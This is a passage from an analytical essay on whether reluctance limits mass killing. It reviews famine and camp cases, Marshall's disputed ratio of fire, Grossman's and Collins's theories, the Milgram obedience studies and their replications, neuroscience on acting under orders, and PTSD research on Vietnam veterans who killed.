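Camp commandants had far more influence. In February 1942 Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied East, complained about the prisoners' deaths to Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command. He wrote that Soviet civilians had been quite willing to feed the prisoners, and that a few sensible commandants had let them, but most had forbidden it and let the men starve. Rosenberg was concerned about German propaganda and lost labour, which makes his admission more credible. A reluctant commandant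 could save men by letting villagers bring food to the fence, without having to defy an order to shoot or find food himself.

The army raised rations repeatedly as the war went on, though never to the level other prisoners received. By then Germany badly wanted workers, which explains the change better than any unease among the staff. Over a million more prisoners died as forced labourers.

The Soviet government had made a famine much worse a decade earlier. After a poor harvest in 1932 it kept demanding grain from Ukraine, where about four million people died. A law of August 1932 let courts sentence people to death for taking grain from collective farms. Brigades of Communist activists, policemen and local people searched houses and took what food they found. In January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine. Within two months the police caught more than 200,000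 people across the affected regions and sent most of them home, where there was nothing to eat. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended to kill Ukrainians.

The brigades had to face their victims, unlike the clerks who worked out the quotas. Lev Kopelev, who joined the searches as a young man and later became a dissident writer, recalled hearing children scream while his group took the family's food. He found it excruciating and told himself not to give in to pity. But his reluctance saved none of the people whose food he took. A search lasted perhaps an hour, and the family died weeks later, when the brigade was somewhere else.

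Objections from more senior officials had some effect. In August 1932 Stalin complained that about 50 district party committees in Ukraine had called the grain plan unrealistic. Moscow lowered the quota more than once that year, which probably left some people with food. The officials may have been as worried about missing the target as about hunger. But when leaders of the Orikhiv district let collective farms hold back grain, Stalin called for prison sentences of five to ten years. In the spring of 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about starvation and brutality in his district on the Don in southern Russia, and Stalin sent grain there. Protest could therefore save lives if it came from someone Stalin was prepared to listen to, such as a famous writer.

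An official who controls food, or who can let people leave, is harder to work around than a man who refuses to shoot, because the official can save the victims just by letting others help them. Killing by deprivation therefore depends heavily on the feelings of a few of the people involved and very little on those of the rest.

### Whether torture wears people out more than killing does

Torture probably wears people out more than shooting does, partly because it takes far more time with each victim. The inspector in Algeria could spend ten hours torturing, while a marksman at Babyn Yar killed someone every minute or so. By the tour blog's count, S-21 had about 300 interrogators, office staff and internal workers, or some 40 prisoners for each of them in more than three years, though much of their work was paperwork. Einsatzgruppe D killed about 200 people for each of its men in one year.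 A torturer who knows the prisoner is also harder to relieve than a man in a firing squad. The Brazilian interviews, despite their weaknesses, also suggest that torture is more wearing.

It doesn't follow that fatigue has limited torture more than it has limited killing. S-21 took in about ten people a day, and a regime that wants confessions from that many prisoners needs only a modest number of interrogators and can continue if it loses some of them. None of these cases includes a prison that stopped torturing because its staff were exhausted, although very few regimes have left records that would be likely to show this.

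Fatigue might still have shortened some interrogations, though nobody has measured how often. It could also have made others worse. Fanon's inspector was worn out, and when a stranger told him to wait his turn for a newspaper, he wanted to have the man to himself for a few hours.

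## Whether soldiers in battle avoid killing

The best-known evidence that ordinary people resist killing comes from battle, where the other side is armed. In 1947 S. L. A. Marshall, the US Army historian whose figure Sharkey repeats, published *Men Against Fire*, a book on infantry combat in the Second World War. He claimed that on average no more than 15 percent of the men in a company fired at the enemy during an entire engagement, and that even in the most aggressive companies only about 25 percent did. He called this share the ratio of fire.

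American Heritage's 1989 article *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* quotes Marshall's claim in more than one form. In the strict form, a man counted as firing if he used a rifle, grenade, bazooka or machine gun at all. But Marshall also wrote that three-quarters of the men would not fire "or will not persist in firing", which groups a man who shot twice and stopped with men who never shot.

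Marshall said that the figures came from group interviews, in which he gathered the survivors of a company soon after a fight and questioned them together for two to four days, until he had reconstructed one day of combat. He gave several reasons why men did not shoot. One was that they had absorbed a fear of aggression so deeply that it held them back without their noticing. He also thought that fear for their own lives paralysed some men, and that in any group, even in an office, most people leave the hard work to a few. Only the fear of aggression amounts to reluctance to kill, so Marshall himself did not think that such reluctance explained every failure to shoot.

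### The missing records

Marshall kept changing the number of companies he said he had interviewed. He gave it as about 400 in the book, 603 in talks at the army's staff college, and a little over 500 by 1957. Roger Spiller, a historian at the college, calculated that 400 such interviews would have taken Marshall until late 1946, when he was already writing the book.

Spiller found no statistical calculations in Marshall's surviving field notebooks and no mention in his letters of a count of how many men had fired. John Westover, the assistant who usually sat in on the interviews in Europe, could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data appeared to have been made up. A historian who had worked with Marshall objected in a letter to American Heritage that he and Marshall had certainly discussed how many men fired. He thought it would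 have been useless to ask soldiers outright, and that an interviewer had to judge from the stories they told. But he agreed that Marshall was wrong to give a figure.

Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall’s Men Against Fire*, published an interview with Frank Brennan, who as a lieutenant had escorted Marshall to a few group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered about half a dozen tired men in a sandbag bunker answering open questions for an hour or two while Marshall jotted down a few notes. Marshall did not press the subject of firing when it came up. Brennan admired the interviews as a way to reconstruct a fight, but they could hardly have produced a percentage for a whole company. Chambers concludes that Marshall’s famous figure was probably a guess. Brennan observed Marshall eight years after the Second World War, so his testimony bears only indirectly on the original claim.

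Marshall still has defenders. According to History News Network, his grandson said that reports in a Texas archive confirm the ratio, but Chambers notes that Marshall's papers contain no statistical analyses.

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded an American rifle company in Germany, thought the figure was absurd and asked how the army could have sent out a patrol. If 15 percent of men were willing to fire, 38 percent of patrols of six men picked at random would have included nobody who would shoot. Leinbaugh also pointed out that an attacking company usually kept one platoon in reserve, so perhaps a third of its riflemen had no occasion to fire.

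Engen (2011) points out in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that Marshall studied most companies in only one action, so even an accurate count could not have shown, as he wanted, that the same men held their fire every time. If chance decided who fired, and 15 percent of the men fired in each engagement, about 80 percent would have fired at least once after ten engagements.

### Armies that complained of too much shooting

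Canadian troops in Europe fought the same enemy as the Americans with similar equipment. Engen read the detailed questionnaires that the Canadian army gave its infantry officers about their experience of battle. When the officers commented on the amount of rifle fire, they usually complained that undisciplined men shot too much. None mentioned too little shooting or men who took no part. Officers might have failed to notice passive men on a scattered battlefield, or preferred not to mention them. But they were willing to criticise their men for wasting ammunition, so they were not simply protecting their units' reputations.

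Between June 1944 and May 1945, British and Canadian weapons specialists also studied over 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, interviewing private soldiers as well as officers. They wanted to know how infantrymen used their weapons, so they were well placed to notice if most men did not use them at all, but they do not appear to have found this.

Ford, Engen and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence again in *SLAM-FEST*, a US Army War College podcast. Engen said that New Zealand's wartime studies, like Canada's, showed very little sign of Marshall's ratio. In his view, the men who fired most were the worst trained, and they fired partly to calm themselves.

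The American evidence is more mixed. Engen acknowledges that some US Army reports independent of Marshall described men not firing as a problem. But when the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's team asked American soldiers what mistakes new men made, the soldiers cited shooting before seeing a target much more often than freezing.

Marshall had seen the same thing on the Pacific island of Makin in 1943. An official account based on his manuscript describes how an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Men fired wildly at bushes and trees and ignored orders to stop, though the engineer admitted that he had only heard shooting. Marshall wrote in his memoirs that he chose not to make an issue of the excessive firing because he already believed that too little firing was the more serious problem.

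It is therefore very unlikely that three-quarters or more of the soldiers in every army held their fire. Some American companies may have come close to Marshall's figure in some battles.

### Right for the wrong reasons?

According to American Heritage, Marshall reported that failure to fire had become less common by the Korean War, when 55 percent of men fired. Marshall's *Commentary On Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea* (1951) is vaguer. He wrote that where the ground allowed it, willing participation was more than double the earlier average, and that most men fired when defending a position at night. His passage on how many men fired contains no counts like those he gave for carbine misfires, where he asked the men in each company to raise their hands if a carbine had ever misfired on them in Korea and reported results from 30 to 85 percent.

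The historian Kelly Jordan accepts Marshall's figures for Korea. According to Chambers's summary of Jordan's 2002 article, Jordan attributes them to smaller squads and more automatic weapons rather than to training reforms based on Marshall's findings. If he is right, this would weaken the case for a deep aversion to killing. A man who holds back with a rifle but fires readily with an automatic weapon is not obviously reluctant to kill, since the automatic weapon will probably kill more people.

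Marshall gave training some of the credit. He also noted that troops in Korea were in constant danger of being surrounded and knew that their survival depended on firing. In the better companies, sergeants and junior officers stayed beside a man until he began to shoot, and everyone shouted a great deal.

Two other defences of Marshall give up his number but keep the general idea, and neither requires soldiers to be averse to killing. In a letter printed in American Heritage's *More On Marshall*, a former squad leader wrote that Marshall was wrong about trigger-pulling but right that very few men "forced the action". That is plausible, but a man who will not lead a charge across open ground may still be ready to shoot from behind a wall. In the 2021 discussion, Matthew Ford argued that Marshall's slogan was useful to weapons designers, who already knew that soldiers shot badly and needed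 a way to say so to an army proud of its marksmanship.

### No target, no shot and a deliberate miss

Soldiers often have nothing to shoot at. The weapons specialists' report of May 1945 described short fields of view and well-hidden positions from Normandy to Germany. In Korea, some companies had to attack along ridges so narrow that only two or three men at the front could fire.

A soldier with a target may still have good reasons to hold his fire. A shot gives away his position, and Canadian units deliberately waited until the enemy was close. One American veteran told American Heritage that a rifleman without orders is usually right to do nothing, because he may hit his own side. On quiet fronts, opposing troops sometimes left each other alone because nobody wanted to die for no reason. The ratio of fire does not distinguish these men from those who could not bring themselves to kill.

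It also has the opposite flaw, because a soldier who aims over the enemy's head counts as firing. Investigators learned about the deliberate misses at Józefów and Krucha because the victims stood close by and the shooters or their comrades later explained them. In an ordinary battle, such misses would be almost impossible to detect among the many unintended ones. A Canadian training manual of 1944 repeated an estimate that it took 75,000 rounds of small-arms ammunition to cause one casualty in the First World War. The Canadian evidence is therefore strong against Marshall's claim that most men did not fire, but it can't rule out that some who fired were trying to miss.

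### Grossman's theory of innate resistance

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, built a general theory on Marshall's figure. In *On Killing* (1995), he argues that most people have an inborn resistance to killing other people, so strong that in many circumstances a soldier will die before he overcomes it. He thinks orders, being in a group and distance from the victim can weaken this resistance. The distress of some drone crews complicates his point about distance. The book became required reading at the FBI Academy.

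Grossman later suggested that the 2 percent of people who lack this resistance to killing have done most face-to-face killing. He drew on a study of Second World War soldiers, which found that 98 percent would break down after 60 days of continuous combat and that the rest tended to have aggressive, psychopathic personalities. But the study only measured who broke down, so it can't show who did the killing. Trauma after killing is also common, but soldiers who killed without hesitation can suffer it too.

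Grossman finds further support in the muskets left at Gettysburg, the American Civil War battle of July 1863. The Union army collected 27,574 muskets. About 24,000 were still loaded and, by Grossman's account, 12,000 contained more than one charge. Loading took up about 95 percent of a soldier's time and firing only 5 percent, so Grossman reasons that most of the muskets should have been empty if the men had been shooting as fast as they could. He infers that thousands of soldiers pretended to load to avoid shooting.

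The loaded muskets have more ordinary explanations. A soldier poured in the powder, rammed down the bullet and put back the ramrod before he fitted the percussion cap that set off the charge, so a man hit just before fitting the cap would have dropped a loaded musket. Others fell while they were advancing or waiting for the order to fire. If a cap failed, a frightened man might have missed it amid the noise and rammed a second charge on top of the first. A blocked musket would fail every time, so a single fault could account for many charges. Soldiers also threw away muskets that did not work, so the army would have collected a disproportionate number of faulty ones.

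The 12,000 muskets with several charges are also few compared with the roughly 160,000 men who fought at Gettysburg. If all of them had belonged to men who refused to shoot, those men would have made up 7.5 percent of the total, though nobody checked the muskets that soldiers carried away. A man who wanted to spare the enemy could simply have aimed high, which would have left his musket empty.

Grossman's remaining evidence is a change in training. After the Second World War, the US Army gradually replaced bull's-eye targets with man-shaped ones that popped up and fell over when hit. He argues that this conditioned soldiers to shoot at people by reflex, and that the share who fired rose to over 90 percent in Vietnam. But the earlier figure in this comparison is Marshall's guess, and weapons and tactics also changed over the same period. Pop-up targets also teach soldiers to spot and hit a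 half-hidden enemy quickly, so more soldiers may have fired because they were more skilled rather than because they were less averse to killing.

More firing doesn't necessarily mean more willingness to kill, or even more killing. Ford and colleagues discuss a captured North Vietnamese soldier who thought his own side fought better because it fired carefully, while the Americans and South Vietnamese shot wildly. *Volume of Fire as an Effective Measurement of Infantry Performance In Battle* (Crenshaw, 1986) examined battles from the Second World War to Vietnam and concluded that machine guns, mortars, artillery and individual initiative had mattered more than the amount of rifle fire. *American Heritage* describes an inexperienced American lieutenant who jumped up during an ambush in 1971 and emptied his rifle while the seasoned South Vietnamese troops around him took cover. The lieutenant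 said he had been taught in training that only a quarter of soldiers fire, so he had to set an example.

Training on pop-up targets may make soldiers faster and more accurate, but the policemen at Józefów killed without it.

### Collins on tension and fear

The sociologist Randall Collins explains clumsy and half-hearted fighting differently in *Violence* (2008). He argues that people become tense and afraid when they confront each other face to face, because hostility goes against a strong human tendency to fall into a shared rhythm and mood with the person in front of them. Most quarrels therefore end in bluster, and when people do fight, they usually fight briefly and badly. Soldiers and police officers miss at distances where they would easily hit a target on a range.

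The nineteenth-century French officer Ardant du Picq had reached a similar view of battle. As Crenshaw recounts, du Picq thought a charge succeeds if the defenders lose their nerve before the two sides meet, and fails if they stand firm. Engen suspects that Marshall took his main conclusion from a simplified reading of du Picq. Citing Marshall weakens Collins's case somewhat, but Collins also draws on photographs, videos and police records.

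The difference between tension and moral aversion matters for atrocity because, according to Collins, people overcome tension most easily by attacking someone weak, outnumbered or unable to resist. When an enemy suddenly collapses, the attackers' tension can turn into a frenzy of killing, which he calls "forward panic". If Collins is right, a soldier who shoots badly in battle might have little difficulty killing the same enemy an hour later, once that enemy is a prisoner.

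The German shootings only partly support Collins. Most of the men at Józefów did shoot helpless people, as he would expect. But many were distressed even though nobody was resisting them, and shooters found women and children hardest to kill, which looks more like moral aversion than fear of confrontation. The shifts at Babyn Yar were also far too orderly for a forward panic.

### From armed enemies to captives

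The ratio of fire in battle isn't even a rough guide to the share of men willing to kill captives, because battle and massacre differ in ways that would have opposite effects on how many men shoot. A soldier who fires may draw fire in return, whereas the men who shot captives at the edge of a ravine were in no danger from them. Those men could also see their targets clearly, and an officer could see whether each man shot. All three differences would raise the share who shoot in a massacre. But a soldier who kills an armed enemy is protecting himself and his friends, so he has a much better excuse than a policeman who kills a child, which would lower it.

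The direct evidence suggests that a much higher share of men will kill. Browning estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads at Józefów kept shooting, while Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25 percent of soldiers fired in combat, when their enemies were trying to kill them. Grossman could reply that Trapp's order and the presence of comrades overcame the policemen's resistance. That may be true, but leaders who organise massacres can nearly always give such orders and have men kill in groups.

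Even if Marshall's figures applied to massacres, they would not imply a strong limit on the number of victims. In the starting case of the simple model, a willing share of 15 percent would leave enough capacity to kill 75,000 of the 90,000 people within reach, and at 25 percent all 90,000 would still die.

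## Laboratory experiments on harming others under orders

Experiments in which the victim is strapped to a chair resemble massacres more than battles do, because the victim cannot fight back. The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments of this kind at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes 40 men from New Haven and nearby towns, including postal clerks, teachers and labourers, who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory.

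Each man drew lots with an accomplice posing as another volunteer, and the draw was rigged so that he always became the "teacher". The experimenter strapped the accomplice, the "learner", into a chair in the next room. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and had to give the learner a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using four increasingly firm phrases. The last was that he had no other choice. If he still refused, the session ended.

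Twenty-six of the 40 men reached 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the procedure had predicted that about one person in a hundred would reach 450.

### How closeness and company changed obedience

Milgram later ran more than 20 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them and found that 43.6 percent of 740 participants gave the maximum shock. The rate varied greatly between versions.

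| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
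| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The last row is good evidence that most people did not want to hurt the learner, because almost nobody used the top switch when they were free to choose. People were more reluctant when the learner was closer. Moving him from the next room to within the teacher's reach roughly halved obedience, though 12 people still held his hand on the shock plate.

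Nearly everyone was willing to help if another person pressed the switch. An organiser could therefore give the worst job to the minority willing to do it by hand and have almost all the others help. The German policemen at Józefów and the soldiers at Krucha divided the work in much the same way.

When two colleagues refused to continue in Milgram's experiment, the number of volunteers who obeyed fell from 25 out of 40 to four. This supports the idea that if a larger group of policemen had stepped out at Józefów, many others might have followed. But Milgram's volunteers had only just met and would never have to live with one another afterwards, so they had less reason than the policemen to fear looking weak.

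These percentages depend on Milgram's procedure and do not measure a fixed human tendency. In *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, Russell (2024) uses Milgram's archive to show that Milgram adjusted the procedure in pilot studies to get as much obedience as he could. When participants could neither see nor hear the learner, virtually everyone continued to the end. Milgram then added the learner's pounding on the wall, because a rate near 100 percent would have left him nothing to compare. Hiding the victim was evidently a powerful way to overcome reluctance, and Russell has applied the same reasoning to the gas chambers.

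### Why distress did not predict stopping

Many of the teachers sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their nails into their flesh. Fourteen of the first 40 laughed nervously, three of them uncontrollably, and one man's fit was so violent that the experimenter had to end the session. An observer watched a confident businessman turn within 20 minutes into "a twitching, stuttering wreck". He muttered, "Oh God, let's stop it", but obeyed to the end.

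According to Milgram, some obedient men showed fears similar to those of the men who refused. Refusal could also be calm. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes a woman he calls Brandt, who told the experimenter that they were there of their own free will and would not continue. She said afterwards that she had not been tense or nervous.

Milgram thought participants' tension came from a conflict between not wanting to harm someone and wanting to obey. If he was right, a person who has firmly decided to stop has little conflict left, while one who keeps pressing the switches remains torn. Distress would then be partly a result of continuing, and there would be no reason to expect the most distressed people to quit. Milgram relied on observers' impressions of distress and gave no figures comparing the two groups, so this evidence is weaker than his counts of who stopped.

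Some teachers tried to help the learner without disobeying. They stressed the correct answer or read it more loudly, according to *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text by Uzelac and Yang. The learner's answers followed a script, so these hints did not change them. Concern for the victim could make people reluctant without making them stop. The text also reports later work by the psychologist Jerry Burger and colleagues, who found that feeling personally responsible played a crucial part in decisions to refuse.

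### Whether participants believed the shocks were real

The most serious objection to Milgram is that many of his participants may have seen through the deception. Russell quotes a participant who obeyed because he reasoned that the experimenters would not risk trouble by seriously injuring anyone. Milgram replied that 80.1 percent of participants later said they had believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real.

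That figure combines people who were certain with people who had doubts. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant that separated the two groups. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed gave weaker shocks on average than the rest. If belief had made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 190 times. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports the team's estimate that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter.

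Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 interviews that the experimenter recorded immediately after the sessions. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that 72 percent of the 46 obedient participants said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. But a man who had just pressed the 450-volt switch had an obvious reason to say this, much as German defendants had reasons to describe their own part in the shootings favourably. The same motive could have affected answers to the questionnaires.

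Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in the Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and they ask why participants would have been so upset if they knew the shocks were fake.

People can be upset by harm they know is fake. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues asked 34 people to give shocks to a computer-generated woman. Everyone knew she was not real, but those who could see and hear her still showed signs of stress, and a few stopped early. Distress is therefore weak evidence that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real.

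Russell argues that participants' doubts about whether the learner was really being hurt hardly matter. The teachers could not see the learner, so even a sceptic was risking another man's safety. One suspicious participant stopped for that reason, saying that he "was not going to take a chance". This argument is a good reason to blame the people who continued, but it is less helpful for measuring aversion, because someone who thinks the victim is probably fine has less to overcome than someone who is sure he is in agony.

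Disbelief that the shocks were real probably raised obedience, although nobody can say by how much. If so, Milgram's results understate how reluctant people are to cause real harm. But the evidence that many ordinary men will kill doesn't depend on his experiments. The policemen at Józefów could not have thought the shootings were staged, and most of the men in the firing squads still continued.

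### Obedience or shared purpose

Milgram thought that obedient people stop feeling responsible and come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue instead that people kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter and believed the research was worthwhile, an explanation they call "engaged followership."

Uzelac and Yang describe experiments that support this account. Appeals to the value of science kept people working at an objectionable task, while phrases that sounded like orders did not. Burger and colleagues likewise found that participants complied less as the experimenter's instructions became more forceful.

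The statements Milgram's participants made at the time fit less well. Jarrett reports that fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants in the interviews mentioned the importance of the experiment, while just under 60 percent said they had been following instructions.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recorded sessions to see how carefully people had carried out the memory test. Each shock was supposed to be part of a five-step sequence, and no obedient participant followed it correctly throughout. Obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4 percent of sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for people who later quit. Most often they read out the next question while the learner was screaming, which made no sense as a way to test his memory.

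The comparison is not quite fair, because mistakes became more common as the screams grew worse, and only the obedient participants completed every round. They may also have been rushing to finish the session. In that case, their reluctance ruined the memory test without preventing any shocks.

Milgram's account implies that leaders who order atrocities mainly need authority, while Reicher and Haslam's implies that they need followers who believe in the cause. If Reicher and Haslam are right, reluctance should be a greater obstacle when the men ordered to kill think the killing is pointless.

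### Modern replications

Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's full procedure. In 2009 Burger published a version that went only to 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. He ended the experiment once participants had shown whether they would go on. He screened out people who might react badly and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their payment. Of 40 people, 28 (70 percent) were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5 percent) in Milgram's equivalent version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

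Of the 33 people who continued past 150 volts in Milgram's experiment, 26 went on to 450. If the same proportion of those who passed 150 volts in Burger's study had done so, about 55 percent of his sample would have reached 450 volts. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that obedience had not fallen much in half a century. In Poland in 2015, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used a similar cut-off and found that 72 of 80 people (90 percent) obeyed.

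Burger also had some participants watch another teacher refuse to continue, and they obeyed about as often as participants who saw no refusal. One refuser may be too few to reduce obedience, even though two were enough in the other study, or the results may differ because the two studies staged the refusal differently.

Niemi, Machery and Doris count 20 replications around the world, some only loosely similar to the original. The finding that many people will follow harmful instructions for a short time has therefore held up well.

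### What orders do to the sense of agency and to empathy

Emilie Caspar (2024), a neuroscientist at Ghent University, has studied how an order affects the person who carries it out. Her experiments use real but mild electric shocks, and participants usually take turns giving and receiving them, so they have no reason to think the shocks are fake.

In a 2016 study of about 60 women, Caspar and colleagues let one participant take a small sum of money from another, in some cases by giving her a shock. Sometimes the participant chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told her what to do. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and the participant who had pressed the key estimated the delay. People tend to judge this delay as shorter when they feel that they caused the tone, so researchers use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. The women judged the delays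 to be tens of milliseconds longer when they acted under orders than when they chose freely.

In 2020, Caspar and colleagues scanned the brains of about 40 people. Participants rated the shocks they gave under orders as less painful for the victim, even though they knew the shocks were equally strong in both conditions. Under orders, they also felt less responsible and had less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. According to *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a later paper from the same group, these areas are active both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. In rodents, switching off the cingulate makes an animal less distressed by another's distress.

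An order may therefore weaken reluctance by itself, before a leader offers alcohol, leave or comradeship. But the effects are modest, and these studies didn't test whether people with a weaker brain response would harm more victims. The same brain areas also respond to many things that just catch a person's attention.

In Rwanda, Caspar and colleagues recorded the brain activity of former perpetrators, survivors and their children as they saw other people in pain. The responses were weaker when the person in pain belonged to the other side of the genocide, even among the children. The study took place more than 25 years after the genocide, so it cannot show whether a weak response had made killing easier for the perpetrators or developed later.

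### Simulated murder and bug-killing

Fiery Cushman and colleagues tested the aversion to violent acts in *Simulating Murder* (2012). Just over 100 people took part. Some performed pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face or smashing a baby doll against a table. Others watched the experimenter do these things, or made similar but harmless movements. All knew that nobody would be hurt. Those who performed the attacks had more narrowing of the blood vessels, a sign of stress, than either other group.

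This suggests that people dislike the act itself as well as its consequences, which would help explain why shooters found it easier to kill from a distance. But there seems to be no large direct replication, and everyone told to perform the attacks could do so despite the stress.

Andy Martens and colleagues studied repeated killing. In *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), students dropped woodlice into a modified coffee grinder that seemed to kill them, unaware that a hidden barrier kept the animals safe. The researchers set how many each student killed at first, then let the students continue at their own pace. Among those who saw some similarity between themselves and the bugs, more killing at the start led to more killing later. A 2010 follow-up found the same effect when it compared students who had first killed under instruction with students who had only practised the movements. A 2012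 study found that individual participants killed more as they went on.

The researchers suggest that people keep killing partly to justify having started. This differs from habituation, because a person could feel just as bad and still continue. Overlapping teams ran the main studies, mostly on students, and no large independent replication appears to exist. Woodlice are also a poor substitute for people. When Erin Buckels and colleagues had students choose among unpleasant jobs in 2013, about half chose to kill bugs or help kill them rather than clean toilets or put a hand in ice water.

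Evidence on longer exposure is scarce. In 2018 Simone Kühn and colleagues reported that adults who played a violent video game daily for eight weeks showed no drop in their brains' response to pictures of people in pain. Playing a game is very different from shooting someone, so the result is weak evidence about whether killers become used to killing.

### Why an hour says little about months

Milgram's first experiment offers a little evidence on whether people grow less willing to continue. Of the 40 men, nine stopped after giving 300 or 315 volts and five more stopped by 375. All 26 who gave the next shock went on to the end. The men therefore became less likely to quit as the shocks rose beyond 300 volts, the opposite of what fatigue would produce. They may have been getting used to giving shocks, but the most reluctant men had already left and the learner had gone quiet, which could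 also explain the pattern.

In the simple model of killing capacity, experiments like these can help estimate the share of people willing to start, but they provide almost no evidence about how many days each person lasts, because a session ends within the hour and the participant goes home. The businessman who was close to collapse after 20 minutes might have refused to return the next morning, or he might have found the second day easier, as Walter Mattner found the tenth truck easier than the first.

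The laboratory also lacks most of the methods commanders used to keep men killing or to replace them. Milgram ended the session when a teacher refused, so each refusal spared the learner further shocks. When Kiebach stopped shooting at Rovno, a soldier took his carbine and continued shooting.

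## Psychological injury among people who have killed

Clinical surveys, unlike laboratory experiments, study people who have killed and have had time to live with it. They are good evidence that killing harms many killers. But most of them began years after the killing had ended, so they are much weaker evidence that the harm ever made killers stop.

### Post-traumatic stress and moral injury

Perpetration-induced traumatic stress means symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) caused by having killed or seriously harmed someone. These include nightmares, flashbacks, avoidance of reminders and constant jumpiness. Psychiatrists have mostly diagnosed PTSD in people who were in danger or suffered violence. Craytor (2023), in *Homicide and Perpetration-Induced Traumatic Stress*, points out that the American Psychiatric Association's definition of a traumatic event does not clearly cover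 a killer's own act. Researchers usually measure this stress by giving people an ordinary PTSD questionnaire and comparing those who say they have killed with those who say they haven't.

*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) defines moral injury as lasting harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's own deeply held moral beliefs. Someone who has never hurt anyone can therefore have it, and a killer can have post-traumatic symptoms without believing that he did anything wrong. Propaganda that persuades men their killing is justified might then spare them guilt without preventing symptoms such as nightmares.

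There is some evidence that the two conditions feel different. In studies that Litz and colleagues review, veterans' exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance, but not with the jumpiness typical of people who have feared for their lives.

Moral injury is harder to measure because researchers still disagree about what it is. Mooren's doctoral thesis from February 2026, *The Moral Weight of Trauma*, traces the disagreement to the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who described moral injury among Vietnam veterans in the 1990s and thought it came from a wrong committed by someone in legitimate authority, such as a commander. Later definitions include a person's own acts, and some treat moral injury as a set of symptoms, such as guilt, shame and loss of trust. Mooren studied refugees, police officers and young adults, and found that moral injury and post-traumatic stress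 can occur separately or together. People troubled by both their own wrongs and other people's were worse off than people troubled by only one. But Mooren did not choose any of these groups because they had killed, so the results provide little evidence about people who have.

### Vietnam veterans who had killed

*Perpetration-Induced Traumatic Stress in Combat Veterans* (MacNair, 2002) is the best-known test of whether killing is associated with worse symptoms. It used the answers of 1,638 combat veterans from the National Vietnam Veterans Readjustment Study, which the US Congress ordered and which surveyed a large random sample of veterans in the mid-1980s. Asked whether they had killed someone in Vietnam, or thought they had, 639 said yes and 963 said no. Most of the people they killed may have been armed enemies, so the veterans who said yes were not all perpetrators in the sense used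 here.

Men who said they had killed averaged 93.4 on a PTSD scale, compared with 71.9 for men who said they had not. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen man who had killed would have had worse symptoms than a randomly chosen one who had not about three times in four.

Scores were higher still, averaging 105.6, among 270 men who said they had been directly involved in killing women, children or old people, or in injuring or killing prisoners or other civilians. Another 154 men who had seen such acts but killed nobody averaged 79.4. When MacNair excluded the men involved in atrocities, the remaining men who had killed averaged 86.5, still well above those who had not killed. Taking part in atrocities therefore seems to have been worse for the men than ordinary combat killing. But the men who committed atrocities may also have killed more people, and nobody asked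 the men how many they had killed.

Men who killed had usually seen more fighting, which is itself a cause of PTSD, so MacNair compared men who gave the same rating to the fighting they had been through.

| Intensity of fighting | Average score, did not kill | Average score, killed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 66.5 (175 men) | 73.7 (6 men) |
| Light | 70.6 (507 men) | 85.5 (118 men) |
| Moderate | 77.9 (191 men) | 91.0 (284 men) |
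| Heavy | 80.3 (59 men) | 101.4 (212 men) |

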